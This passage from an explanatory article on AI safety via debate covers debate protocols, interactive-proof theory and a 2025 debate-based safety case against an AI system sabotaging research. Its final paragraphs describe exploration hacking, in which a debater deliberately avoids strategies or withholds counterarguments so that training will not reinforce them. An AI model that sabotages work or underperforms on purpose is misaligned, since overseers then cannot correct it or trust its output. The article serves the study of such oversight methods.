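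Many researchers use "interactive proof" for systems with any number of provers, so debate can be called one too. That usage is fine as long as authors say how many provers there are and what they assume about them. Researchers who keep the two separate can still draw on forty years of useful theory, because ideas from one field can be used in the other even where the guarantees don't carry over.

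*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* links the robust computations that Chen and colleagues study to the stable arguments that some debate protocols need. It measures an argument's stability with *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the theory of queries, and shows that robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. If a prover falsely claims a majority by reporting 700 yeses from 1,000 people, checking one answer chosen at random from all 1,000 exposes the lie at least 20% of the time. Bob's method samples only from the 700 reported yeses, which raises that minimum to about 29%.

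The same paper proves that, with only black-box access to human judgement, any protocol that reliably finds a flawed subclaim needs a number of questions proportional to ρᵈ, where d is the number of steps and 1/ρ is Bob's chance of success at each step. Doing better requires structure in the judgements. Chen and colleagues' protocol for low-degree oracles, which uses algebra from the theory of interactive proofs, shows how much such structure can help.

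The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is looking for a similar transfer. Prover-estimator debate dropped the counterarguments in the original version, and the institute asks whether techniques from multi-prover interactive proofs could help restore them, along with cross-examination. The new protocol would also have to keep its protection against obfuscated arguments. Such work can use a technique without relying on the theorem it came from, but the new protocol then needs its own proof.

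### What each proposal proves

The 2018 paper relies only on alternation. Irving and colleagues prove only the theorem, then use it as an analogy when they argue for debate with human judges.

The papers on protocols for bounded debaters cite the 2018 theorem as their starting point, but they don't use it as a premise. Doubly-efficient debate, prover-estimator debate and the protocol with sampled subclaims each have their own proof, and none gets its guarantee from IP = PSPACE.

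The single-prover work of 2026 is closer to IP = PSPACE but does not rely on that theorem either. For robust computations, Chen and colleagues apply existing interactive proofs only to the program around the oracle, so they never have to express a person's judgement algebraically. They cite both PSPACE theorems to explain the problem, but their guarantees come from new proofs about robust computations and low-degree oracles.

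### The 2025 safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI system doing research for it will not sabotage the work. The system runs in an offline data center for, for example, 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data center.

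The argument has four main claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to optimal play.
- Debaters who play this well give wrong answers only rarely.
- The error rate stays low in use, because the developers keep training the system through debate.
- A few errors are not enough to cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

Neither PSPACE theorem is evidence for any of these. Buhl and colleagues mention that debate with cross-examination reaches NEXP if the debaters have unlimited computing power, but they call this assumption unrealistic. They instead require that Bob need at most a polynomial factor more computation than Alice. The first claim then needs a proof that debaters within this limit can come close to optimal play.

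The second claim needs another proof. Buhl and colleagues imagine a computation M that follows every possible argument and counterargument to its end and puts each final question to a simulated human judge. Running M would take far too much compute. The developers would have to prove that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and then argue that M's answers are mostly true. This approach uses the idea behind the 2018 theorem, since M goes through the whole tree of possible debates and a real debate follows one path through it. But the theorem can't serve as the proof, because it applies only to debaters who play perfectly.

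Buhl and colleagues planned to use prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished. The corrected theorems of 2026 supply part of what their safety case needs for stable arguments, but don't show that training will find a good Bob. The safety case also needs evidence that M's answers would survive small errors, but that box in the diagram is empty. In a forum version of the sketch, UK AISI lists an open problem: whether polynomial-time algorithms can play both sides of prover-estimator debate. Another weakness is that Alice could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, which cross-examination would expose.

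Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument along these lines. One major gap is *exploration hacking*, in which a system avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to learn about. In the debate on F, Bob would be doing this if he deliberately answered z = 0 with y = 1. Soundness against any prover would help, because holding back can't help a single prover get a false claim accepted. So far, with people as judges, that protection exists only for computations that can tolerate some wrong answers.
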